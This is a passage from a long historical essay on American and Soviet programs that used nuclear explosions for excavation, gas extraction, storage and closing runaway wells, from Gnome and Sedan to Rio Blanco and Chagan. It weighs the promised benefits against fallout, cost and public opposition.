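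Although no bomb was exploded at Cape Thompson, scientists took fallout there from a Nevada explosion in 1962 to see how water would carry it across the tundra. They left about 15,000 pounds of contaminated soil buried in a mound. Local people found out only thirty years later, when Dan O'Neill, a researcher at the University of Alaska, obtained documents about the experiment (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The government removed the soil in 1993.

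### Gnome and Sedan

Livermore designed Gnome, the first explosion of the Plowshare program, to find out whether a nuclear explosion in a salt bed could store heat for making steam and electricity and produce isotopes for science and medicine. The test had nothing to do with digging. On 10 December 1961, several hundred people, including guests from 13 countries, gathered near Carlsbad, New Mexico, to watch. The three-kiloton device lay about 1,180 feet down, at the end of a hooked tunnel that the blast was supposed to seal.

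The planners had overlooked water trapped in the salt. The water flashed into steam and broke through the seal, and a few minutes after the explosion a radioactive cloud came out of the shaft. Officials closed the exit road and had cars washed. When a reporter asked Teller what kind of vapor was escaping, he answered, "White vapor!" The AEC said the spectators' exposure was higher than expected but acceptable. The program never produced electricity this way.

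Sedan, on 6 July 1962, was the first full-scale test of nuclear digging. A 104-kiloton device, which got less than 30 percent of its energy from fission, exploded 635 feet below the Nevada desert and moved about 12 million tons of earth. Johnson compares the predicted result with the actual one.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crater depth | 310 feet | 320 feet |
| Crater radius | 735 feet | 600 feet |
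| Crater volume | 9.7 million cubic yards | 6.7 million cubic yards |
| Height of cloud | about 4,000 feet | about 15,000 feet |
| Radioactivity released | 6 percent | "slightly more" |

The forecasters predicted the crater's depth almost exactly, though they were extrapolating from chemical explosions and nuclear charges of about one kiloton. They were much less accurate about what would escape from the crater. The cloud rose nearly four times as high as they expected because the gas came out hotter. Nordyke and colleagues later estimated that about 10 percent of the radioactive debris escaped, two-thirds more than forecast. If up to 30 kilotons of the energy came from fission, the escaping debris was roughly what a three-kiloton fission bomb would leave.

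Winds carried detectable amounts of fallout as far as South Dakota and Illinois. In Utah, health officials found radioactive iodine in milk. The iodine collects in the thyroid glands of children who drink the milk. The AEC said this short-lived iodine posed no great danger. State officials said they would take contaminated food off the market and send the AEC the bill.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Annual Report to Congress for 1963* states that work on the Sedan crater had "conclusively proved" that thermonuclear explosives could safely move earth on a large scale. Sedan proved that they could move earth, but one explosion in a desert that the government had already set aside for bomb tests could not prove that they were safe near a town or a farm.

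### Palanquin, Buggy and Schooner

Canals would need rows of charges and would have to cross hard rock as well as desert soil, so the AEC ran a series of smaller cratering tests in Nevada.

Palanquin was a 4.3-kiloton explosion in hard rock in April 1965. Pell writes that it left an unexpected crater, released more radiation than predicted and sent debris about 8,000 feet up. A 1963 treaty forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, and Palanquin's cloud nearly drifted into Canada.

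Later tests went better. In March 1968 the AEC set off Buggy, a row of five charges of about 1.1 kilotons each, fired simultaneously. Toman reports that Livermore had successfully designed it by adding together the upward motion expected from neighboring charges. Schooner, in December 1968, was a 30-kiloton explosion in hard rock. The results from Schooner and Cabriolet, a 2.3-kiloton test in January 1968, led Livermore to raise its estimates for hard-rock craters by about 7 percent in radius and 12 percent in depth. The technology was improving, but Toman concedes that none of the many proposed excavation projects had come "to fruition".

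### Who judged the safety

The AEC both promoted most of this work and judged its safety. In August 1961 the peaceful program moved from the weapons-testing division to a new division within the agency. *Isthmian Canal Plans* (1964), a planning document for the canal, makes the AEC responsible for supplying and firing the explosives and for "assuring safety" when they go off.

Livermore's scientists were confident in public. In 1961 Nordyke wrote that nuclear excavation could be "completely safe". In 1964, after the release at Gnome and the fallout from Sedan, he and his colleagues still promised "complete radiological safety" in remote areas. They had a technical basis for optimism, because deeper burial and cleaner explosives would have reduced the fallout. But their promise depended on explosives still under development, and Chariot had shown that fallout could be dangerous even in a remote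 area.

Outsiders could not easily check these claims. Estimating the dose from an explosion requires knowing which radioactive isotopes it releases and how much of each, and the AEC kept much of this information secret because it could reveal how weapons worked. Johnson, one of the program's leaders, doubted that it could make great progress unless the public could examine and debate all the relevant facts, which suggests that not everyone at Livermore wanted to avoid scrutiny. But he also considered "public confidence and acceptance" the greatest problem facing Plowshare. That wording implies that safety was already established and the public only had to learn about it.

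The promised benefits also shaped which questions people asked first. Distillations argues that the program's supporters looked for problems that a big explosion could solve, instead of asking whether an explosion was the best solution. Chariot fits this description, since Livermore chose the site before it had a convincing use for a harbor there.

The engineering also had gaps. Digging a canal with explosives saves money only if the blast leaves a clean, deep ditch whose sides stay up. Ernest Graves, an Army engineer who went to Livermore in 1962 to lead a group working on nuclear excavation, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that "the scientists knew nothing about this" until the engineers arrived and started raising it. His account may flatter his own profession, but it agrees with the highway papers of 1964. In those papers, more than six years into the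 peaceful program, another Army engineer called slope stability the most critical concern in using a nuclear crater.

### The sea-level canal

The canal was the project most likely to justify all this work. The existing Panama Canal lifts ships over the land through locks, which limit how large the ships can be. A sea-level canal would need no locks but much more digging. In 1960 a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that such a canal would probably not be economical in the foreseeable future without nuclear methods. Johnson expected nuclear explosives to make it several times cheaper. Unlike the Alaskan harbor, the canal had plausible users and no cheap alternative, so the project could have brought large benefits that would not have come otherwise.

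In September 1964 Congress authorized $17.5 million for a study. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission of five private citizens and former officials, including Milton Eisenhower, the former president's brother. The AEC and the Army engineers supplied most of the technical work, but the commissioners did not have to defend either organization's program. They considered routes through Panama, Colombia, Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and sent survey teams into the field.

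The two main nuclear routes were Route 17 in eastern Panama and Route 25 in Colombia. Livermore's 1964 plans included salvos of charges fired together, with yields of up to 35 megatons. Shaking from salvos that large could have damaged buildings in distant cities. By 1970, according to Toman, designers had reduced the largest salvo to 11 megatons in Panama and 13 in Colombia, mainly by placing the charges closer together so that they reinforced one another. Either route would still have needed more than 100 megatons in all, about a thousand times the energy of Sedan. The largest single charge would have been 3 megatons, 29 times the yield of Sedan and 100 times that of Schooner, the largest test in hard rock. The rock along the routes was also wet, unlike the dry rock in Nevada. Toman expected the water to make the craters larger, but nobody had tested this with a large nuclear explosion.

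Forecasts of fallout along the routes suggested that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. Toman's plan would also have moved people out of the areas with the strongest shaking. People further out might stand outdoors, away from buildings, so that nothing fell on them. If a tall building in a distant city looked too weak, the authorities could empty it during each explosion, or buy it and tear it down. Toman thought buying a few buildings would not change the economics, which may be true, but the estimates of a few cents per cubic yard were for a crater in an empty desert and included none of these costs. After Palanquin, people along the routes also had a reason to distrust forecasts of where fallout would go.

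By mid-1969 the study was in trouble. *Avoiding an Elastic Collision with Knowledge*, a chapter in a history of the canal plan, lists failed treaty talks, delayed nuclear tests, opposition to the surveys in Panama and Colombia, and the discovery of unstable clay shale. The shale made Graves's question urgent, because a ditch with collapsing sides would need the ordinary digging that the explosives were supposed to replace. The commission brought in leading soil experts but was less willing to pay for a ten-year baseline study that marine biologists wanted. They hoped to learn what would happen when species from the two oceans mixed, which was a risk with any sea-level canal, including one dug by machine.

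In its 1970 report, thirteen years after Plowshare began, the commission advised the government not to make any current decision about the canal "in the expectation that nuclear excavation technology will be available", and recommended conventional methods instead. Pell interprets this as a finding that nuclear excavation was not technologically feasible, but the quoted advice is more limited, and the Environment & Society Portal summarizes the commission's conclusion as "unproven".

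In the same year, Toman wrote that the canal's prospects looked favorable "from a technical viewpoint". The two judgments are closer than they seem, because Toman was asking whether anything then known ruled the method out, and could reasonably answer no. The commissioners had to decide whether the government should plan around it, which required a much higher probability that it would work. They also had an alternative, since they thought ordinary machinery could dig the canal. The United States has never built a sea-level canal by either method.

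## 1967 to 1977: Nuclear gas extraction and the end of the American program

By 1970, when the canal commission advised against counting on nuclear digging, the AEC already had a more promising use for its explosives, which was freeing natural gas from deep rock. A charge set off at that depth leaves no crater and should release almost no fallout. Gas extraction also had customers, unlike the harbor at Cape Thompson, and Soviet engineers were already trying it in their own oil and gas fields. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reviewed the gas program in April 1974. It reported that fifteen American pipeline companies had cut their deliveries in the winter of 1972–73 because they were short of gas, and that federal forecasters expected the shortage to worsen until at least 1990. The Rocky Mountains held huge amounts of gas, but in rock so tight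 that ordinary wells could not collect it at a profit.

### How an explosion frees gas

Gas reaches a well by seeping through pores and cracks, and in tight rock it seeps slowly. A nuclear charge set off thousands of feet down opens a round cavity full of hot gas, which grows until its pressure falls to that of the rock above. As the cavity cools, molten rock runs to the bottom and the roof falls in. The collapse leaves a *chimney*, a tall column of rubble through which gas moves freely, surrounded by cracked rock. The gas company then drills into the chimney and draws off the gas.

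Heiss (1967), in *The Economic Potentials of Natural Gas Production Stimulation by Nuclear Explosions*, a study for the AEC, gives a rule for the size of the chimney:

radius in feet = C × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3) ÷ (rock density × depth in feet)^(1/4)

Density is relative to water, and C depends on the rock, with a value of about 270 in most of the rock where the AEC had tested. The chimney is about five times as tall as its radius, and Heiss guessed that the cracks would reach four radii out. Greater depth makes the cavity smaller. The later Rulison test used a larger charge than Gasbuggy, the first test, but at about twice the depth, and its cavity had a radius of 78 feet, compared with 80 for Gasbuggy.

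A chimney works like a very wide well, but a well's flow increases much more slowly than its radius because it depends on the radius's logarithm. By the simplest formula Heiss gives, replacing a six-inch-wide well that drains 160 acres with a chimney 80 feet in radius would roughly triple the flow. If cracks out to 340 feet carried gas as freely as the chimney, the flow would be about six times the original. The economics therefore depended on the cracks and on whether they stayed open under the weight of the rock.

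The explosion also contaminates the gas. Fission produces krypton-85, which reacts with almost nothing and stays mixed with the natural gas. Fusion leaves tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and neutrons from either reaction create more of it nearby. Tritium replaces ordinary hydrogen in methane and water molecules, so filters cannot remove it from the gas. Clean devices, which relied heavily on fusion, were therefore less suitable for gas extraction than for digging, and Heiss saw some advantage in fission explosives. Heiss estimated that burning off the first two or more chimneyfuls would remove about 95 percent of the contamination. The company could then dilute the rest with ordinary gas.

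### What the forecasters promised

Gasbuggy's planners predicted that one explosion would make 67 percent of the gas in the surrounding rock recoverable, seven times as much as conventional methods would. Pell calls the prediction conservative.

Heiss estimated that nuclear explosives would add at least 18 years to the national gas supply, and perhaps more than 55, if experiments confirmed what scientists then believed. The lower figure assumes an average of 10 billion cubic feet of gas under each square mile of the Rocky Mountain basins, of which companies could recover about half. It also assumes that demand would grow by 3 percent a year, when it was actually growing by 6 percent. The higher figure assumes five or six times as much gas per square mile, which Heiss acknowledged was an upper bound.

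Other promoters made similar claims. *Status of gas-stimulation technology employing nuclear explosions* estimates that if each well produced for 50 years, about 300 trillion cubic feet of gas could be recovered, roughly equal to all proved American reserves. The Austral Oil Company, which proposed the Rulison test, expected 10 to 12 trillion cubic feet in the Rulison field alone. Its *Nuclear experiment in recovery of natural gas* calls this gas much more valuable than the oil explorers hoped to find on Alaska's North Slope.

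Heiss was more cautious about individual wells. A 10-kiloton explosion in Gasbuggy's rock formation would free gas worth about $525,000 over 20 years, at 15 cents per thousand cubic feet, but the explosive, drilling and safety work would cost about $900,000. Of the four cases Heiss examined, only the one with the most gas clearly earned a 6 percent return at 1967 costs.

The AEC's consultant therefore did not expect a well like Gasbuggy to be profitable. AEC officials later told GAO that even before the test they had believed a profitable well would need several explosives. The promised benefit was gas from a later, cheaper process that the early tests would help develop. Chariot's promoters had made a similar argument only after they found no customers for their harbor.

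### Gasbuggy, Rulison and Rio Blanco

The AEC carried out three gas tests with private companies. The table gives cost and gas figures from GAO and yields from the U.S. Department of Energy.

| | Gasbuggy | Rulison | Rio Blanco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 December 1967 | 10 September 1969 | 17 May 1973 |
| State | New Mexico | Colorado | Colorado |
| Yield | 29 kt | 40 kt | three charges of 33 kt |
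| Cost | $5.7 million | about $8 million | about $8.4 million |
| Industry's share | 40 percent (El Paso Natural Gas) | 80 percent (Austral Oil) | 85 percent (CER Geonuclear and partners) |
| Gas forecast, cubic feet | 3.7 billion | 1.7 to 7.1 billion | 20 to 25 billion |
| Estimate after testing | 0.9 billion | 2 to 6 billion | none by early 1974 |
| Main contaminants | tritium, krypton-85 | tritium | tritium, cesium-137, strontium-90 |

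After testing the Gasbuggy well, the participants expected it to produce more than five times as much gas as conventional wells nearby, not far short of the promised factor of seven, but only a quarter of the forecast volume. At Heiss's price, all the gas was worth about $135,000. The explosion itself had gone almost exactly as planned, creating a chimney 333 feet high against a forecast of 334. A Bureau of Mines official told GAO that the volume forecast was wrong because conditions in the rock differed from those the forecasters had assumed.

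Rulison produced about 210 million cubic feet of gas in one month, and the well's estimated lifetime production stayed within the forecast range. But the single charge had reached less than a quarter of the thickness of the gas-bearing rock, as its designers had expected.

The designers of Rio Blanco tried to reach more of the rock by stacking three charges in one hole, roughly 400 feet apart, so that their chimneys would join into a column 1,400 feet high. The chimneys did not connect. The operators began production tests in November 1973 and stopped them after six days, partly to analyze a rapid drop in pressure. GAO reported a few months later that gas was coming only from the top chimney, but Pell writes that the top chimney was the one without gas. GAO's account is probably more reliable because it draws on the participants' discussions at the time.

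The companies sold none of the gas. They burned much of it off during testing, which released its tritium into the air. Pell writes that the AEC would not permit Austral to sell the gas from Rulison, but according to GAO, the AEC had neither allowed nor forbidden sales, because nobody had applied. At Rio Blanco, the burning stopped because cesium-137 was discovered. After tests in 1974 found strontium-90, federal regulators would not allow sales.

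The contamination may not have been very dangerous to customers. A Livermore study estimated that diluted gas would add less than 1 percent to the radiation people receive from natural sources. But people could get the same heat from ordinary gas, so they had little reason to accept even a small dose. The AEC would also have had to change its rules, because anyone who burned the gas at home would otherwise have needed a license to use radioactive material.

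### What $82 million bought

By 1974 the government and industry had invested about $82 million in nuclear gas extraction, according to the Department of Energy. The department's history estimates that 25 years of production, covering all the gas judged recoverable, would have returned only 15 to 40 percent of this:

$82 million × 0.15 = about $12 million

$82 million × 0.40 = about $33 million

The investors would have lost between $49 million and $70 million, and more after accounting for the wait for income. If the income had come in evenly over 25 years, and the investors could have earned 6 percent a year elsewhere, its value at the start would have been only about half the total.

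The three tests cost only about $22 million. GAO cites AEC estimates that by mid-1973 the AEC had spent $33.7 million on the technology and private firms had spent about $46 million. The AEC spent roughly three-quarters of its share on research and on developing explosives. The companies spent $15.5 million on permanent staff to keep up with the field.

The sum shows that the experiments would not have paid for themselves as gas wells, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a mature process, because an industry can spread its research costs over every later well. A federal task force on gas technology described a program of 5,680 nuclear wells. Spread over that many wells, $82 million comes to about $14,000 each, a small fraction of the price of a single explosive. Whether the technology could have been economical depends on the cost of each additional well and the cost of getting the gas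 another way.

### The competition from hydraulic fracturing

In hydraulic fracturing, crews pump fluid into a well under high pressure to crack the rock, and sand in the fluid holds the cracks open. Companies had long used the method in thousands of wells but had not made it work in the deep, tight formations of the Rocky Mountains. Fracturing those formations would take far more fluid, and some of the rock contained clay that could swell when wet and block the gas.

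The task force compared the two methods in April 1973, and GAO then varied the task force's assumptions. The figures below are for a basin in Wyoming in 1980, in dollars per thousand cubic feet at the well, and include a 15 percent return for investors.

| Assumptions | Nuclear | Hydraulic |
|---|---|---|
| Task force | $0.66 | $0.63 |
| Favorable to each method | $0.51 | $0.63 |
| Unfavorable to each method | $1.10 | $0.89 |

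GAO estimated that gas at 70 cents to $1.40 could compete with other new supplies, so nuclear extraction might have been profitable at the estimated 51 cents. That estimate assumed that the cracks would stay open for the life of the well, but AEC and Bureau of Mines officials disagreed about whether they would, even for the tests already done. It also assumed that the explosive would cost $250,000. GAO chose this figure itself because the AEC had not updated its prices since 1964 and would have kept a new one secret. Crews would also have had to fire six 100-kiloton charges one after another in the same hole, which nobody had tried. The estimate left out equipment to cool and clean the gas, which the task force expected to add 10 cents.

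Even in the favorable case, then, the benefit over the alternative was only 12 cents per thousand cubic feet, before counting any harm. The task force's nuclear program would have needed 29,680 explosions over 35 to 65 years, or more than one a day. For Rio Blanco, officials had evacuated an area within about 7.5 miles of the site, asked people farther out to stay away from buildings, and emptied every mine within 53 miles. After Rulison, the AEC settled 326 damage claims for a total of $155,676. The Department of the Interior worried that repeated explosions would collapse mines in the region's oil shale, which held perhaps six times as much recoverable energy as the gas. But hydraulic fracturing would have needed four times as many wells and might have used a lot of water in a dry region.

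The comparison with large-scale hydraulic fracturing was uncertain partly because, before the fiscal year that began in July 1973, the government had paid for research only on the nuclear method. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, complained to GAO that the nuclear method looked worse because researchers had studied it enough to find its problems. Her complaint was reasonable, but the government could have learned more about hydraulic fracturing earlier for much less than it spent on explosives. Congress finally gave the AEC $800,000 to evaluate hydraulic fracturing, so the agency that had promoted the nuclear method was now also testing the alternative.

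By 1976 the federal energy research agency was supporting several fracturing techniques. In *ERDA Research in Fracturing Technology*, Komar (1976) expected companies to adopt new techniques quickly after a successful demonstration, which was another promise made before the tests. Companies did later use hydraulic fracturing to extract gas from the tight rock of western Colorado, and by 2009 they had 84 drilling permits within three miles of the site of the Rulison explosion. The gas could be extracted without nuclear explosives, although nobody could have been sure of this in 1967.

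### Why the tests stopped

Public opposition had stopped one gas project before Rulison. In 1967 the Columbia Gas company and the AEC proposed Project Ketch, which would set off a 24-kiloton charge under a state forest in Pennsylvania and store gas in the resulting chimney. The company talked about local economic development, but a newspaper reported in a headline that the project would employ "2 to 4 Men". Opponents collected 4,600 signatures, and at a public forum in April 1968 the audience questioned the project's representatives for more than three and a half hours. Columbia Gas withdrew its application for the site within three months.

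Lawsuits by conservation groups helped delay the Rulison explosion but did not prevent it. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970, gave critics another way to challenge nuclear tests. It required federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, and to invite public comment. The AEC had agreed to an environmental study for Chariot under pressure from biologists, but the law now required it to prepare a statement for Rio Blanco. The statement set out the expected radiation and acknowledged that the benefits of the gas had to outweigh the economic and environmental costs. The AEC wrote the statement itself, and the test went ahead.

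State governments had less legal authority. In 1969 the AEC's chief lawyer told Congress that commercial gas explosions would apparently be exempt from state and local regulation. The agency promised not to set off a charge at Rio Blanco unless Colorado officials agreed, but it described this as a courtesy. Bills introduced in Congress in 1968, 1969 and 1972 would have let the AEC sell explosions to gas companies without state consent, but none passed.

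In February 1973, the AEC and the Department of the Interior promised Colorado's governor that they would consider more gas explosions only if a full assessment of Rio Blanco gave "strong assurance of the validity of this energy option". This promise was more useful because it tied permission for further tests to a result that others could check. When production fell short, Interior officials doubted that the limited follow-up tests then under discussion could meet the condition. The industrial sponsor of the next project, Wagon Wheel in Wyoming, wanted to fire five 100-kiloton charges in late 1973, but the AEC had not decided whether to ask for the money. *Chemical & Engineering News*, in *Gas stimulation still has way to go*, reported that no further nuclear gas tests were planned.

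In November 1974, Colorado voters amended the state constitution to require a statewide vote before anyone could set off a nuclear explosive in the state. The gas program had already stalled, but the amendment made a revival much harder, because Colorado had some of the best sites and promoters would now have to win over a majority of its voters. In 1976 a representative of the federal energy research agency, whom Pell quotes, told a conference that the method was "not commercially attractive" at its current stage and that public acceptance, which had never been favorable, was now "downright hostile".

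It is hard to say whether poor economics or public opposition did more to end the program, because each made the other worse. Safety measures and environmental statements made tests more expensive, while poor results gave the public less reason to tolerate further tests. If Rio Blanco had produced the 20 billion cubic feet of gas its sponsors expected, the companies would at least have had a reason to keep fighting for the program.

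### The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The act abolished the AEC the following January and divided its work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research, including nuclear weapons and what remained of Plowshare.

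The law addressed the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear technology, but mainly because of concerns about nuclear power stations. Critics argued that an agency that promoted reactors could not be trusted to judge their safety. The 1973 oil embargo had also strengthened the case for one agency to direct all energy research. Plowshare may have contributed to the loss of trust. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 7* argues that the program damaged the AEC's credibility and strengthened the environmental and anti-nuclear movements. That falls short of saying Plowshare caused the AEC's breakup, and the dispute over reactors would have existed without the program.

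Gas extraction involved the same conflict of interest. Under the approval process that AEC officials outlined to GAO, a company that wanted to use explosives commercially would have applied to the AEC's general manager, whose job was to develop atomic energy. It would then have needed licenses for the gas from the AEC's director of regulation or, in some states, from a state agency. After 1975, a separate commission with no explosives program of its own was responsible for licensing decisions.

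### When Plowshare ended and what it cost

Accounts of Plowshare give different dates for its end. The last explosion was in May 1973. Power Magazine says the government dropped the program in 1974, while the Department of Energy dates its end to June 1975, the close of the fiscal year. Pell gives 1977, the year the Department of Energy replaced ERDA. The 1977 date may reflect work that continued after the program lost its budget, such as closing the test sites.

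Estimates of the cost differ because they cover different things. The $82 million is for gas extraction alone and includes private money. Power Magazine's figure of $770 million is for the AEC's spending on the whole program, in 1996 dollars. That is roughly $160 million to $190 million in late-1960s dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. GAO's cost figures for the three gas tests leave out the nuclear material in the explosives and federal employees' salaries.

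## 1965 to 1988: The Soviet program of industrial nuclear explosions

The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon on 29 August 1949, according to NTI's *Semipalatinsk Test Site*. On 10 November, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky told a United Nations committee that his country was not stockpiling atomic bombs but using atomic energy at home for "blowing up mountains, changing the course of rivers, irrigating deserts". Nordyke (1996), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, calls this "somewhat overblown rhetoric". Soviet engineers did not begin such work until 1965. Because Vyshinsky described a civilian program when only the weapons program existed, his statement comes closer to a pure cover story for weapons work than anything in the American memos of 1958.

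Some Soviet engineers did believe in using nuclear explosions for industry. In 1956 G. I. Pokrovskiy wrote that radioactive contamination was not "an insurmountable obstacle" to nuclear mining and construction, and that it was time to start experiments. But the Soviet government was then calling for a complete test ban, and in 1958 its chief delegate to a conference in Geneva attacked Plowshare as a "cover" for weapons tests. Nordyke presumes that this position delayed a Soviet program until the mid-1960s.

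The program, called "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy", belonged to the ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons, and a weapons designer headed the program. Other ministries sponsored the explosions they wanted. Between 1965 and 1988, the program carried out 122 explosions with 128 devices to study 13 uses. Most devices yielded 2 to 20 kilotons. Nordyke later counted only twelve field experiments in Plowshare.

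Other accounts give 124 explosions, because people disagree about which ones to include. Nordyke counts five at the Semipalatinsk weapons test site in Kazakhstan but omits others that only tested new explosives or ways of placing them. He also omits a July 1982 event because it does not appear in the atomic energy ministry's documents, although Russian seismologists list it as an oil-field explosion. The higher figure probably includes two such borderline cases.

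| Use | Explosions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic study of the Earth's crust and mantle | 39 | Profiles to depths of 125 to 185 miles |
| Underground storage, mostly of gas condensate | 25 | Industrial use, but several cavities flooded |
| Oil and gas extraction | 21 | Higher output in most projects with published results |
| Experiments in salt at Azgir, Kazakhstan | 17 | Little published |
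| Reservoirs, dams and a canal | 10 | One working reservoir |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four closed |
| Waste disposal, ore breaking and coal-mine safety | 5 | Mixed |

Most of these results come from the Russian atomic energy ministry, which inherited the program from the ministry that ran it.

### Chagan and the complaint from Washington

The program began with an explosion much like Sedan, the American cratering test of 1962. On 15 January 1965, Soviet engineers set off a 140-kiloton nuclear device about 580 feet under the dry bed of the Chagan River, at the edge of the Semipalatinsk site. They wanted to catch spring floodwater for farming in dry regions. The crater was about 1,300 feet wide and 330 feet deep, and its raised lip dammed the river. Efim Slavskiy, the minister in charge, was reportedly the first person to swim in the new lake.

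The reservoir worked, and in the 1990s people still watered cattle there. But about 20 percent of the explosion's radioactivity had escaped into the air. Decades later, the radiation on the crater's lip was still more than a hundred times the natural level, although it was normal 500 feet away.

The United States and Japan detected fallout from Chagan over Japan. On 19 January the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that radioactivity had escaped from a Soviet underground test and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. It said the amounts measured so far would not give anyone a measurable dose. But the 1963 treaty prohibited spreading any amount of radioactive debris across borders.

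Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin replied on 22 January, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The Soviet government said the explosion had been deep underground, and that so little debris had leaked that fallout abroad "should be excluded". American officials had taken Chagan for a weapons test that leaked by accident. After several more exchanges, they let the matter drop without getting a fuller explanation. Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed* lists Chagan as a violation of the treaty.

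*The Limited Test Ban Treaty 50 Years Later* (Beyond Nuclear, 2013) describes documents showing that American underground tests sometimes leaked across borders too. This weakened Washington's position, but it kept complaining. In a December 1975 note, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State*, it protested three recent Soviet explosions and mentioned 19 earlier ones. None of the three recent explosions is on Nordyke's list of peaceful explosions, so the complaints were not only about the civilian program.

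Soviet scientists said the country needed more than 50 such reservoirs, but they dug only one more crater of this type, with a much smaller charge. The crater's sides slumped when groundwater flooded it.

In 1969 and 1970 the Soviets set off three larger explosions, of 31 to 84 kilotons, on the Mangyshlak Plateau near the Caspian Sea. The stated purpose was to see whether the ground would sink and form basins for water. Two basins formed, but there is no record that anyone tried to use them. Russian newspapers later reported that the military had really been looking for a place to test megaton weapons. Nordyke finds this consistent with the history of Soviet testing, since both superpowers were developing large warheads and the existing Soviet test sites limited the size of explosions. The reports remain unconfirmed, but they would explain why the basins apparently went unused.

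The program also set off seven explosions of 9 to 103 kilotons in salt at Azgir, and Soviet officials never explained why. Nordyke suggests they may have been weapons tests moved from Semipalatinsk, a way to create cavities for later industrial use, or both.

### The Taiga canal experiment

The largest Soviet plan was a 70-mile canal to carry water from the north-flowing Pechora River toward the shrinking Caspian Sea. Engineers proposed digging the middle 40 miles with several hundred nuclear explosives, and early estimates put the cost at a third to a half that of ordinary methods. Nordyke thinks the planners may have wanted to compete with the American proposal for a canal across Central America.

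In March 1971 the Soviets tested the idea in the southern part of the route, where the ground was wet sand and gravel. The experiment, Taiga, used three 15-kiloton devices in a row. The trench was 2,300 feet long and almost 50 percent wider than expected, but only 33 to 50 feet deep because its sides had collapsed. The unstable clay shale in Panama had raised concerns that the sides of the American canal would collapse too. Although the devices were much cleaner than Chagan's, several countries detected the fallout, and the United States and Sweden protested.

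The planners kept the canal in their program for several more years. By the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned it, after academics and officials objected to the environmental effects of moving so much Arctic water south. Their objection applied to any method of digging, so a cheaper method did not resolve it.

### Seismic sounding

The most common use was seismic surveying, which produced nothing that could be sold. From 1971, the Ministry of Geology set off nuclear charges at intervals along lines 900 to 2,500 miles long, and hundreds of portable seismometers recorded the waves. Geologists can work out what lies below from how fast the waves travel through rock and how layers bend or reflect them. The ministry had already used chemical explosions to map the crust to depths of about 20 to 25 miles. Nuclear explosions let it map several times deeper, into the mantle.

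The atomic energy ministry says the data confirmed about twenty gas deposits in Siberia. Confirming a deposit is less than finding one, and chemical explosions can also explore the upper few miles of the crust, where companies drill for gas. Nordyke expects the main value of the data to be scientific. Even that benefit was delayed because for many years the Ministry of Geology kept the data to itself and had little computing power to analyze them.

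### Storage in salt

Gas condensate is a valuable mixture of light hydrocarbons that stays liquid under pressure. In the Orenburg and Astrakhan fields it came with corrosive hydrogen sulfide, so storing it above ground would have required expensive tanks. A nuclear explosion in deep salt can leave an open cavity for storage. Molten salt runs to the bottom, hardens and traps most of the radioactive debris. Operators can then fill the cavity with condensate through the hole drilled for the explosive.

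The method worked well at first. Two cavities near Orenburg were in industrial use from 1974 to 1993. At Astrakhan the program made 15 more between 1980 and 1984, often firing the charges a few minutes apart to limit the shaking in the nearby city. The operators filled seven with condensate, used two for waste and kept six in reserve. The cavities reportedly let the gas plant open much earlier than conventional storage would have.

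In 1987 engineers noticed that the six empty cavities were shrinking. With nothing inside to resist the pressure of the surrounding salt, they lost up to 40 percent of their volume. Their walls cracked, and five filled with water. A cavity at Karachaganak in Kazakhstan also flooded, as did five of the nine still standing at Azgir.

Flooding ruins the storage and dissolves the salt that holds the radioactive debris. According to the official account, no radioactive brine from Astrakhan has reached the surface, but the Russian academician Yanshin reported radioactive springs there in 1994. An assessment in 1985, when all the Astrakhan cavities were new, would not have shown this problem.

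### Oil and gas

Soviet engineers had more success than American engineers in freeing oil and gas. In the Neva project in eastern Siberia, only 4 of 40 exploratory wells had looked commercially useful. Six explosions of 13 to 16 kilotons then raised the flow of gas more than twentyfold. Nordyke suggests that the limestone and dolomite there responded better than the American shale. In the oil projects with published results, output rose by about 40 to 80 percent.

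These percentages are relative to what engineers had expected each field to produce without the explosions. They do not show how much the same field would have produced with more water injection or with hydraulic fracturing instead. The projects without published results may have done worse. One of them was a 10-kiloton explosion in a layer of gas-bearing rock only 16 to 43 feet thick, and Nordyke interprets the lack of published results as a sign that it failed.

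At the Grifon oil project near Perm, two explosions in 1969 raised output by 50 to 60 percent. By 1978, however, radioactive cesium and strontium were appearing in nearby wells, and over the next ten years the contamination spread to about 65 production wells. The atomic energy ministry has confirmed that regional refineries will not accept oil from the site. The increase in output overstates the project's benefit if no refinery will take the oil.

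### Runaway gas wells

The best case for peaceful nuclear explosions is the gas well fire at Urtabulak, which burned for almost three years until a nuclear explosion put it out in 1966. The well was losing more than 420 million cubic feet of gas a day. Crews could not easily reach it underground, partly because nobody had recorded the exact path of its lower section. A nuclear explosion could squeeze a well shut from 80 to 160 feet away, so they did not need to hit it directly. Engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed roughly 115 feet from the well, inside a thick layer of clay that would hold the seal.

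| Gas field | Date | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urtabulak, Uzbekistan | September 1966 | 30 kt | Fire out in 23 seconds |
| Pamuk, Uzbekistan | May 1968 | 47 kt | Flow stopped after seven days |
| Mayskii, Turkmenistan | April 1972 | 14 kt | Well closed |
| Krestishche, Ukraine | July 1972 | 3.8 kt | Well closed |
| Kumzhinskiy, northern Russia | May 1981 | 37.6 kt | Well not closed |

Nordyke suggests that the last attempt failed because engineers did not know accurately enough where the well was. The atomic energy ministry reports no radioactivity above natural levels at the surface after any of the five attempts.

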